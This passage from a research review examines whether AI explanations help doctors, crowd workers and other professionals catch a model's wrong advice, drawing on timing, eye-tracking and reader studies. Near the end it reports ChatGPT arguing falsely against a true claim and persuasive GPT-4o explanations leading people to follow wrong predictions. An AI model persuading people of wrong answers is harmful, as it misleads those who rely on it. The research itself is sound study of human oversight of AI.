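Some participants who saw perfect heatmaps did very well, but others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could say what pattern the AI was using.

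### Noticing a bad explanation

People sometimes notice bad explanations and think less of the model as a result. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. This happened regardless of how accurate the system had been when they used it.

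This is the clearest evidence here of people noticing bad content, but it concerns their opinion of the system, and people who think less of a system may still follow it. For example, Chu's participants rated the random maps 0.66 points lower than the sound ones, and some said the maps highlighted the wrong places, but their guesses didn't measurably change.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Misleading images often persuaded people more than mistakes in text did. People were more likely to question the AI when its image and text contradicted each other, perhaps because they could notice the contradiction without knowing which one was wrong.

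### What deceiving participants can show

In ordinary use, a strange explanation often comes with an unusual case or a weak model, so it is hard to tell which of these made a person reject the advice. Researchers can rule out the other two causes by secretly replacing the explanation. Telling participants would spoil the test, because they would look for faults they might otherwise have missed.

But the researcher also decides how often bad explanations come with wrong predictions. The two were strongly connected in Jabbour's trial but unconnected in Chu's experiment, so people in Chu's experiment had nothing to gain from treating a bad map as a warning. If a hospital's model tends to produce strange heatmaps when it is wrong, the staff could learn to use them as a warning. None of these experiments can show how strong that connection is for a model in real use.

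Participants may also be more trusting than they would be at work. They have reason to assume that researchers are showing them something sensible, and Chu and colleagues asked their participants to consider the maps. But a busy doctor may have less time to examine a heatmap than a study participant does.

The faults in these experiments were often obvious, too. The insulin experts removed anything that looked medically plausible, but real explanations can look sensible and still be wrong. For example, a patient's age and bone density are related, so an explanation based on one could closely match the predictions of a model that uses the other. People who miss obvious faults will probably miss subtle ones, but we can't assume that subtle faults will put people off just because obvious ones do.

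Most of these studies were also short, and people might get better at spotting bad explanations with practice. The 2026 experiments on AI advisers suggest that practice alone isn't enough. Without feedback on the right answers, people found an adviser that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had always been right.

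## Whether people look at explanations at all

People who followed the model despite a random heatmap may not have looked at the heatmap. To find out whether people look at explanations, researchers have timed them, placed hidden instructions in explanations and tracked eye movements.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the explanation appears | Whether people had time to read it | What they did with that time |
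| Instruction hidden in the explanation | Whether people read that line and obeyed it | Whether the others skipped it, skimmed it or refused |
| Clicks on an optional explanation | Whether people opened it | Whether they read it |
| Eye tracking | Where people looked, and for how long | What they understood |

### An instruction that most people missed

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would read them. When the data suggested otherwise, they turned the paper into an exploratory study of what participants had done.

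The 283 participants, recruited online, each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw grades, credits, family background and debts, gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then answered again. The model was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each fact had affected the model's answer, presented as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a written text.

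In the second round of data collection, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's data and the model's prediction. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87% failed this one.

Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that almost nobody had done the task seriously, but they later doubted their test. They found no obvious group of people clicking at random, and quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones (75.1% of final answers given within two seconds were right, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds). Easy cases probably get quicker answers, so this doesn't show that reading is useless. The researchers also concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. It appeared in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer was correct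 and the model agreed with it.

Some participants might also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The 87% is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who missed that sentence, which they had little reason to read. It doesn't measure how often people ignore explanations in general.

### What decision times show

Participants spent less than five seconds on the model's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. That is long enough to glance at highlighted facts or find the longest bar, but not to read a paragraph carefully.

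People took about half as long over their second answer when the model agreed with their first. Agreement had much the same effect on people who had no explanation to read, so part of the difference must come from having nothing to reconsider. But people probably also paid less attention to explanations when the model agreed. A text explanation made the second answer take about four times as long as no explanation did, whether or not the model agreed. It therefore added about half as much time when the model agreed, so people seem to have spent about half as long on the text.

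People took 3.2 times as long to give their second answer with bar charts as with no explanation, and 1.9 times as long with highlights. These differences are weak evidence of how interested people were, because a text takes longer to read than a few coloured cells. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small devices, unstructured text also delayed people's choices more than structured explanations did.

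Timing studies also differ in when they start measuring. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word and timing began only once the whole text was visible, so someone who read along could have finished reading before timing began.

Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) timed the whole decision and found that adding a rule to the prediction didn't meaningfully lengthen it. Workers may have skipped the rules, or they may have read them and spent less time on the other facts.

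*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a clinical study, gives some reason to doubt that people read explanations more when they disagree with the AI. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images, so they seem to have given the explanations some attention. But they took no longer when they disagreed with the AI or when its explanation was wrong. These times included reading the case itself, which could have hidden a difference of a few seconds.

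### Did the explanations change anyone's mind?

When the model disagreed with their first answer, Spillner's participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights made no measurable difference.

These figures are odds ratios, although the paper describes them as how many times "as likely" people were to switch. For someone who would otherwise switch a third of the time, odds 6.5 times as high mean switching about three-quarters of the time. The estimates are also very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.0 to 21.7 for text and 1.2 to 20.7 for bar charts.

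The comparison is also weaker because the groups differed in more than the format of their explanations. The groups with no explanation and with highlights took part in the first round and saw model answers that the researchers had scripted. The groups with texts and bar charts took part later and saw answers from a real model, which the researchers had held to the same accuracy. All three formats showed how much each fact had counted, but the later groups may have switched more because of something other than the format.

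Across all groups, people switched in 48% of disagreements when the model was right and 34% when it was wrong. People's own doubts could explain this 14-point gap, since they were probably less sure of their first answer when that answer was wrong. Coincidental agreement can't explain it, because every case began with a disagreement.

The breakdown by explanation gives little sign that reading helped people judge the advice:

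| Explanation and participants | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. People with experience did better with texts but not with bar charts, which misled them slightly more often than they corrected them. Spillner and colleagues reported these subgroup results without testing them statistically. If the texts did cause people to switch answers more often, people weren't ignoring them, but many weren't using them to catch the model's errors.

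### Where physicians looked when advice was unsafe

Eye tracking can separate attention to an explanation from attention to the prediction beside it, which timing can't do. Researchers usually count fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician examined a mannequin standing in for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experimenter playing the nurse asked for doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician chose the doses, saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed the original doses.

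The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, in words;
- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of dying in the short term;
- the five facts that had counted most;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

The AI was fictitious. In two of the six scenarios its advice was dangerous, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

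Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). For the explanations, the averages were 94 in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, with overlapping confidence intervals. Physicians also rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself, and that explanations didn't "rescue" physicians from bad advice.

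The data support that conclusion only weakly. If 94 and 75 are averages for a single explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together received about 76 more fixations when the advice was unsafe, roughly 30% of the increase for the whole screen. Nagendran and colleagues say the study had too little statistical power to detect a difference in fixations on the explanations, so physicians may well have looked at them somewhat more in those cases.

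The researchers also showed the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely would not have revealed what was wrong with an unsafe dose. Physicians could also recognise an extreme dose without them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether physicians would study an explanation that did expose a mistake.

### Looking at the explanation instead of the evidence

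Even an explanation that people look at closely can make their checking worse, if they look at it instead of the case. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a study of 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants and regularly planned shifts.

Participants reviewed six suggested changes to a nursing schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off. They did this once with explanations and once without, in varying order. The explanations were very short, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

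| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time on the advice and explanations | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in gaze were statistically significant, but acceptance and confidence barely changed. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this to mean that people used the explanations for reassurance instead of checking the schedule themselves.

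That may be right, but some of the shift occurs simply because explanations add text to the advice area. People also spent less time looking at the schedule, an average of 104 seconds instead of 124, though the researchers don't treat changes in absolute time as reliable. The study counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't measure whether accepting them improved the schedule, so it can't show that less checking led to worse decisions.

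Three participants never noticed the explanations. When asked whether they had seen any, one manager said no. Most of the participants who engaged with the explanations called them useful.

*Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from textile-fibre production. People who saw saliency maps trusted the model more and looked less at the input data than people who didn't. The study had only ten participants, split between two groups, so this is weak evidence at most.

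People can look at an AI display without spending less time on the evidence. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (2024), experts examining dental X-rays looked at the software's interface for 5.5 seconds with AI support and 2.3 seconds without it. They didn't spend measurably less time on the X-ray itself.

### Sending people back to the X-ray

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation meant to direct people's attention to the evidence. Fifty-six medical students, resident physicians and attending physicians each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Every X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the 24 recommendations were wrong. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was.

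Half of the participants also had a "View evidence" button. It opened a card naming a region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, heatmap or confidence score, so people had to look at the X-ray to use it.

| When the AI was wrong | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
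| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The cards increased both gaze measures more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The published estimates imply that they increased gaze shifts by about 36% when the advice was wrong and 17% when it was correct. People with cards looked at the X-ray for longer mainly because they took longer overall, since the share of decision time they spent on it didn't change measurably.

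Han and colleagues designed the study to measure checking, not accuracy. They treat the 5-point difference in rejecting wrong advice as background information and don't claim that the cards improved diagnosis.

We also can't be sure that wrong advice made the cards matter more. The same six X-rays came with wrong advice for every participant, and they may have been more ambiguous than the other 18. Han and colleagues adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty, but acknowledge that this can't fully solve the problem. The groups also differed in experience. In one of the two groups with cards, 10 of 14 participants were students.

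People also didn't open the cards very often. Han and colleagues recorded whether participants took at least one checking action, such as zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. Participants who had the card took a checking action in 37.5% of wrong-advice cases, so they opened the card in at most 37.5% of those cases. Either the cards had a large effect in a minority of cases, or seeing a button labelled "View evidence" was enough to make some people look again.

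### Why gaze is not understanding

A person can use an explanation to catch unsafe advice only if they notice a problem in the explanation. Eye tracking can show that they looked at the explanation, but not that they noticed the problem.

In Han's data, people sometimes looked for themselves and still reached the wrong answer. Participants in the group with cards accepted the wrong advice in about a third of the cases where they had taken a recorded checking action. Han and colleagues also point out that more gaze shifts can mean that someone is confused by the image or struggling with the interface.

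Gaze is also a poor guide to how useful people find an explanation. Nagendran's physicians rated past cases by far the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 out of 4, yet past cases drew the most gaze relative to their size on the screen. Physicians may have looked at them longer only because they had more text to read. None of the four explanations drew more gaze from the physicians who rated it higher, though with 19 people the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

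The physicians also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's advice and explanations as when looking at the patient, chart or monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so some of the time they spent on the AI screen may have involved little careful thought.

Asking people what they used doesn't settle whether they look at explanations, because they may not know what influenced them. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people judge loan applications and report which parts of the screen had mattered to their decisions. They put the facts about the loan first, the explanations second, and the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. This contradicts the claim that people follow predictions and ignore explanations. But in Alufaisan's experiment, only 16 of the workers who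 saw predictions said they had mainly followed the AI, and 80 described using the data without mentioning the AI, even though predictions had improved accuracy on one of the two tasks.

Eye tracking records where people look without relying on their memory or self-knowledge. It is now fairly common in medical AI research, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) used it with dermatologists. But people who wear tracking glasses know that researchers are watching where they look, so they may study the screen more carefully than they would at work.

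### When people pay attention

People sometimes skip an explanation because they don't know it is there. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine people never opened the optional explanations for a system's hints. Three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Showing the first page of the explanation along with the hint, so that people didn't have to find a button, led them to use the explanations more.

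People seem to look more when a model's answer contradicts or surprises them. Spillner's participants spent longer on the model's answer when it contradicted theirs, and Nagendran's physicians looked more at the screen when the recommended dose was dangerous. But in both studies, people may have been reconsidering the case or the recommendation without thinking much about the explanation. Checking also takes effort, and people may not think it's worthwhile when they already feel sure.

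The content of an explanation may affect where people look next. "Reduction of overstaffing" gives a reason to accept a change, while "check the angle at the base of the lung" directs a clinician to part of the X-ray. This difference could explain why the nurse planners looked less at the schedule and Han's participants looked longer at the X-ray. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the idea needs a direct test that pairs the same advice with each kind of explanation.

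If people look closely at explanations mainly when a model surprises them, they will pay the least attention when they and the model have made the same mistake. Spillner's participants almost never caught such mistakes, since they abandoned an answer that the model agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

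## Clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students, who knew little about the task and stood to lose only a small bonus. Professionals are trained and have to answer for their mistakes, which might make them better at using explanations. But the clinicians in Jabbour's trial gained little from heatmaps that exposed a model's bias.

Medical researchers usually test how clinicians use predictions and explanations with a **reader study**, named after radiologists' "reading" of images. Clinicians judge cases with known diagnoses under three conditions: with no help, with a model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. No patient's treatment depends on their answers, so these studies show how experts use the help, but not whether they would use it the same way when responsible for a patient.

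### Two studies of melanoma diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a reader study in which 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, had to tell melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are harmless moles. Each clinician judged the same 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in each of the three conditions, at least two weeks apart.

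The explanations used dermatologists' vocabulary. The model looked for features from a list that specialists had approved, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and predicted melanoma if it found at least two of the melanoma features. The screen named the features the model found and outlined where they were.

The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi recognised. Clinicians scored 66.2% without help.

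| | Prediction | Prediction + explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model, all lesions | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's prediction improved accuracy by about 6 points, and the explanation added less than one more point, which could be chance (p = 0.34). But with explanations, clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model's decisions rose by 18%.

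They also agreed with the model significantly more often. The model's balanced accuracy was 81%, which implies that explanations raised agreement with correct predictions by about 2 percentage points and with wrong ones by about 5. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 1-point decrease to an 11-point increase. Still, the pattern resembles the hotel review results, where the heatmap made people agree more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

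Unlike the prediction-only screen, the explanation screen also showed whether the model had found strong or weak evidence. Clinicians could have used this to judge when to doubt the model, but they trusted it about equally (6.95 out of 10 when the evidence was strong and 6.96 when it was weak).

A year later, the same research group reported a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 lesions each, first with predictions and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

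| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| Tested without AI | Yes | No |
| Model's balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Other tasks when AI help was available | Rating confidence and trust | None |
| Gain from adding explanations | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |

The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for the larger gain. Its model was more accurate, its dermatologists had only one task, and it showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, while the earlier study showed all of them. The last difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 paper says it mainly showed features the model detected with high confidence.

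The difference between the two studies may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that two studies of the same true effect would often differ by this much. Even within the 2025 study, the 51 dermatologists who took part online gained 3.2 points, a significant improvement, while the 25 who came in person gained 2.3 points, which wasn't significant in such a small group.

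The main weakness of both studies is that the dermatologists all saw the explanations last, after they had judged the same lesions once or twice and practised working with the model. The 2025 paper cites research showing that radiologists remember few of the images they have seen, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have controlled for this practice.

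Some of the 2025 gain may also have come from dermatologists following a good model more often. In the 753 judgments in the study's gaze analysis, they agreed with the model 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If the model was about as accurate on these lesions as in its own tests, that rise alone would add about 1.4 points to accuracy, even if the dermatologists were no better at spotting the model's errors. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for correct and wrong predictions, so we can't check whether the rest of the gain came from better judgment.

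#### What the dermatologists' eyes did

The 2025 study tracked dermatologists' eyes with webcams online and with a dedicated device in person. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the model.

| Average fixations per lesion | Agreed with the model | Disagreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Prediction + explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

The researchers suggest that disagreement made dermatologists examine the lesion more thoroughly. But ambiguous lesions could cause both more looking and more disagreement.

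Explanations added two or three fixations per lesion, which is unsurprising because they put more on the screen to look at. The published counts don't separate fixations on the explanation from fixations on the lesion, and the explanation's outlines lie on top of the lesion. When the model was wrong, the number of fixations didn't differ significantly with and without explanations. As with the intensive-care physicians, the gaze data give no clear sign that explanations helped anyone notice a mistake.

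Dermatologists with more years of experience made fewer eye fixations, but they gained no more from explanations than less experienced dermatologists did. In a 2024 study, clinicians who used dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) more regularly gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. The two studies measured experience differently, so it is unclear whether explanations help experts more than beginners.

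### Boxes around signs of eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In its mild stage, the only signs may be a few tiny lesions, which even specialists miss. An explanation that points to them could be more useful than one that highlights a word in a hotel review, because an ophthalmologist can look at the spot and see whether there is a lesion.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a model that divides a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for signs of disease, and averages the scores to make its prediction. The explanation consists of up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The boxes therefore show part of the actual computation, as the word weights of a linear classifier do. In test images that ophthalmologists had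 marked up, about 95% of the boxes contained a lesion.

Six ophthalmologists judged 60 images in each condition. A third of the images showed healthy eyes, a third mild disease and a third moderate disease. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 75% of them.

| | No help | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
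| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The prediction again produced most of the gain. The boxes added 2.8 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 360, which is too few to rule out chance.

On mild disease, only the condition with boxes was significantly better than no help. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude from this that explanations helped most with difficult diagnoses, but the difference of nearly 12 points between the two conditions with AI could be chance (p = 0.13). A benefit is plausible, since pointing to a tiny lesion should matter most when disease is mild, but confirming it would take a larger study.

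The time saved is better established. Ophthalmologists were about four seconds faster with boxes than with the prediction alone, perhaps because they no longer had to search the whole retina. They were also faster when the model was wrong, which is a concern because those images need more checking. Their accuracy on these images didn't measurably change, but the study had only 15 of them per condition and could have missed a substantial effect.

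The study also had only six readers, and three of them co-wrote the paper. Its statistical analysis treats the 360 answers in each condition as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than published.

### How good the clinical evidence is

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. In one of the best, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons each grade the tumours in 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the map did not improve it significantly further.

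According to the review, 31% of the decision changes that the maps prompted were incorrect, so most were correct. There were probably very few changes. If each one turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, a net gain of 0.8 points implies about 18 changes in 875 judgments. The maps probably did little harm or good because they rarely changed a decision.

The reader studies give a fairly consistent picture of how much predictions and explanations contribute:

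| Study | Gain from the prediction | Further gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | 6.1 points | 0.9 points |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Not tested | 2.8 points |
| Djoumessi and colleagues, retinopathy | 14.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Jin and colleagues, brain tumours | 5.2 points | 0.8 points |

Explanations helped slightly in every study, although only the 2025 melanoma result was statistically significant. Together, the results suggest a small benefit more than none. However, practice could also have produced the improvement in the melanoma and brain-tumour studies, where explanations came last.

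Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and only eight as low (these add up to 52, so there is a small error somewhere). The ratings partly reflect study size, because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and the median study had ten.

According to the review's descriptions, several of the eight studies rated best for risk of bias measured only whether clinicians liked or understood the explanations, not whether explanations improved their decisions. Only two, Jin's and one by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), compared diagnostic accuracy with a prediction alone and with an explanation added. The second tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer and found that they became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

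The review's overall figures look much more favourable, but they don't measure how often explanations improve decisions. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on clinical decisions, the review classifies 23 as positive. These include Jin's study, for which it cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, though nearly all of that rise came from the prediction.

Far fewer studies looked at safety. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations make people less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically, and two of them found that they did. Cabitza and colleagues ran both, using unusual designs. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other showed evidence for and against a diagnosis. These are good ideas because they give clinicians something to compare, but the studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

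In a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this experiment but left it out of their main synthesis because it used explanations designed by hand.

Examples and medically meaningful concepts may help clinicians more than heatmaps do. The largest study behind this suggestion, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), compared heatmaps with images altered to change the model's prediction. The 118 participants preferred the altered images and understood them better, but they weren't medical experts, so the study is weak evidence about clinicians.

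The review also omits both melanoma studies, which would have been among its largest, and the retinopathy study, even though it searched for papers up to November 2025.

### Professionals at work

In reader studies, professionals lack much of the information they normally have. The dermatologists saw a photograph but not the patient's history. Half of the lesions were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are harmless. Observing professionals at work shows what they do when they have more information and their decisions have consequences.

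*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

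Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly used their tool's results in their final decisions, and they worked to relate each result to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the tools' results played little part in their decisions. These findings are an exception to the idea that people simply follow predictions. They don't show that explanations would help, because no department had a version of its tool that gave explanations, and the lung-cancer radiologists managed to use theirs without them.

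Professionals can also accept part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions about real sepsis cases with an AI's help, in an experiment rather than live care. Explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the AI, but clinicians often chose which parts of its advice to follow, reject or delay, which the researchers call "negotiation". Measuring how often clinicians follow the AI can't capture this, because each recommendation is counted as either accepted or rejected.

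#### Overriding a risk score in child welfare

The best field evidence that professionals can catch a model's mistakes comes from a child-abuse hotline. Workers there decide whether a call warrants an investigation, with the help of a tool that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied whether the workers noticed.

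Workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it differed from what the tool should have displayed, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did this without an explanation of the score. The finding doesn't show how well workers would spot errors in a properly calculated score.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed child welfare workers who used a risk prediction tool. The workers relied on details of the case that the model didn't capture, and on their own beliefs about what the tool could and couldn't do. They also knew that its predictions didn't fully match what they were trying to decide. The tool estimated longer-term risk, for example, while workers had to consider whether a child was safe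 now. Pressure from the organisation affected their decisions too, so agreement with the score didn't always mean that a worker believed it.

This may explain part of the difference between the hotline and the crowd experiments. A worker who has heard something in a call that wasn't among the model's inputs has a reason to reject its score, while a person judging whether a hotel review is fake has only the same text as the model. Highlighting words can't supply missing information, but a list of the model's inputs might help a worker see what was left out.

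#### What field studies leave out

Few studies have tested explained predictions in clinical work. Ud Din and colleagues found only four that took place with real or nearly real patient encounters, and the results they report differ:

- Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with heatmaps. According to the review, the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.
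- Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that grades narrowing of the neck arteries from ultrasound videos and explains its results in real time. Diagnosis improved significantly across three centres.
- Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. Clinicians found one type of explanation useful in about 72% of cases, but usefulness ratings don't show whether their decisions improved.

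These studies are more realistic than the melanoma experiments but provide less evidence about explanations. If physicians ignore a prediction that comes with a heatmap, the heatmap may not have helped, or they may have already known the answer from examining the patient. If diagnosis improves, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement. The hotline and radiology studies are similarly limited because their tools gave no explanations to compare.

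A hospital that already shows doctors a model's predictions and explanations could measure how the explanations affect decisions made with all the usual information and responsibilities. It could keep showing every prediction but hide the explanation for a random half of cases. It would then need to record doctors' decisions and the eventual diagnoses, and separately analyse the cases where the model was wrong.

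## Explanations written by language models

The explanations that clinicians saw were mostly heatmaps, boxes and outlines that marked part of an image. Language models instead write out reasons for their answers, usually without being asked. These written reasons may be more useful. Spillner's participants changed their answers more often when they had a text to read, and ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions helped Cohen's students both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Other recent experiments also found that text often changes what people decide, but their results are mixed on whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

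### What a written rationale explains

A rationale written by a language model mostly describes the case. It may include statements such as that a planet has 14 moons or that a scan shows fluid around the lungs, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model. A feature attribution describes the model instead. For example, a heatmap may mark "my" as the word in a hotel review that most affected the prediction. Whether it did depends on the model's arithmetic, so readers can't check this by rereading the review.

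An explanation written by a language model may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for text about why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates three qualities: faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the model's computation), plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). An explanation that misdescribes the computation can still be useful, for instance if it mentions a fact the reader had overlooked.

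A language model can also argue fluently for either side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claim is true. ChatGPT argued against it by stating that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted "more than 13", a mistake readers can see without knowing any astronomy. Explanations that only highlight words can look odd, but they can't contradict themselves in this way.

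Written explanations could therefore make people more gullible, because they are persuasive, or more critical, because they contain more to check.

### Persuasive explanations of ordinary predictions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tests what an explanation adds to a prediction. Half of its 320 participants judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. GPT-4o made the predictions and was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

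Accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), and mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected those explanations to produce the largest increase.

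If a model is right 70% of the time, following its predictions 5 percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong, should raise accuracy by 2 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't clearly rise because explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as right ones. People who saw only the prediction seemed best at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers don't report a significance test for that difference. The study could also have missed a gain as small as 2 points.

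People took much longer to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the clock started only once the whole text was on the screen. They may have been rereading it or deciding whether to believe it. The extra time didn't make them measurably more accurate.

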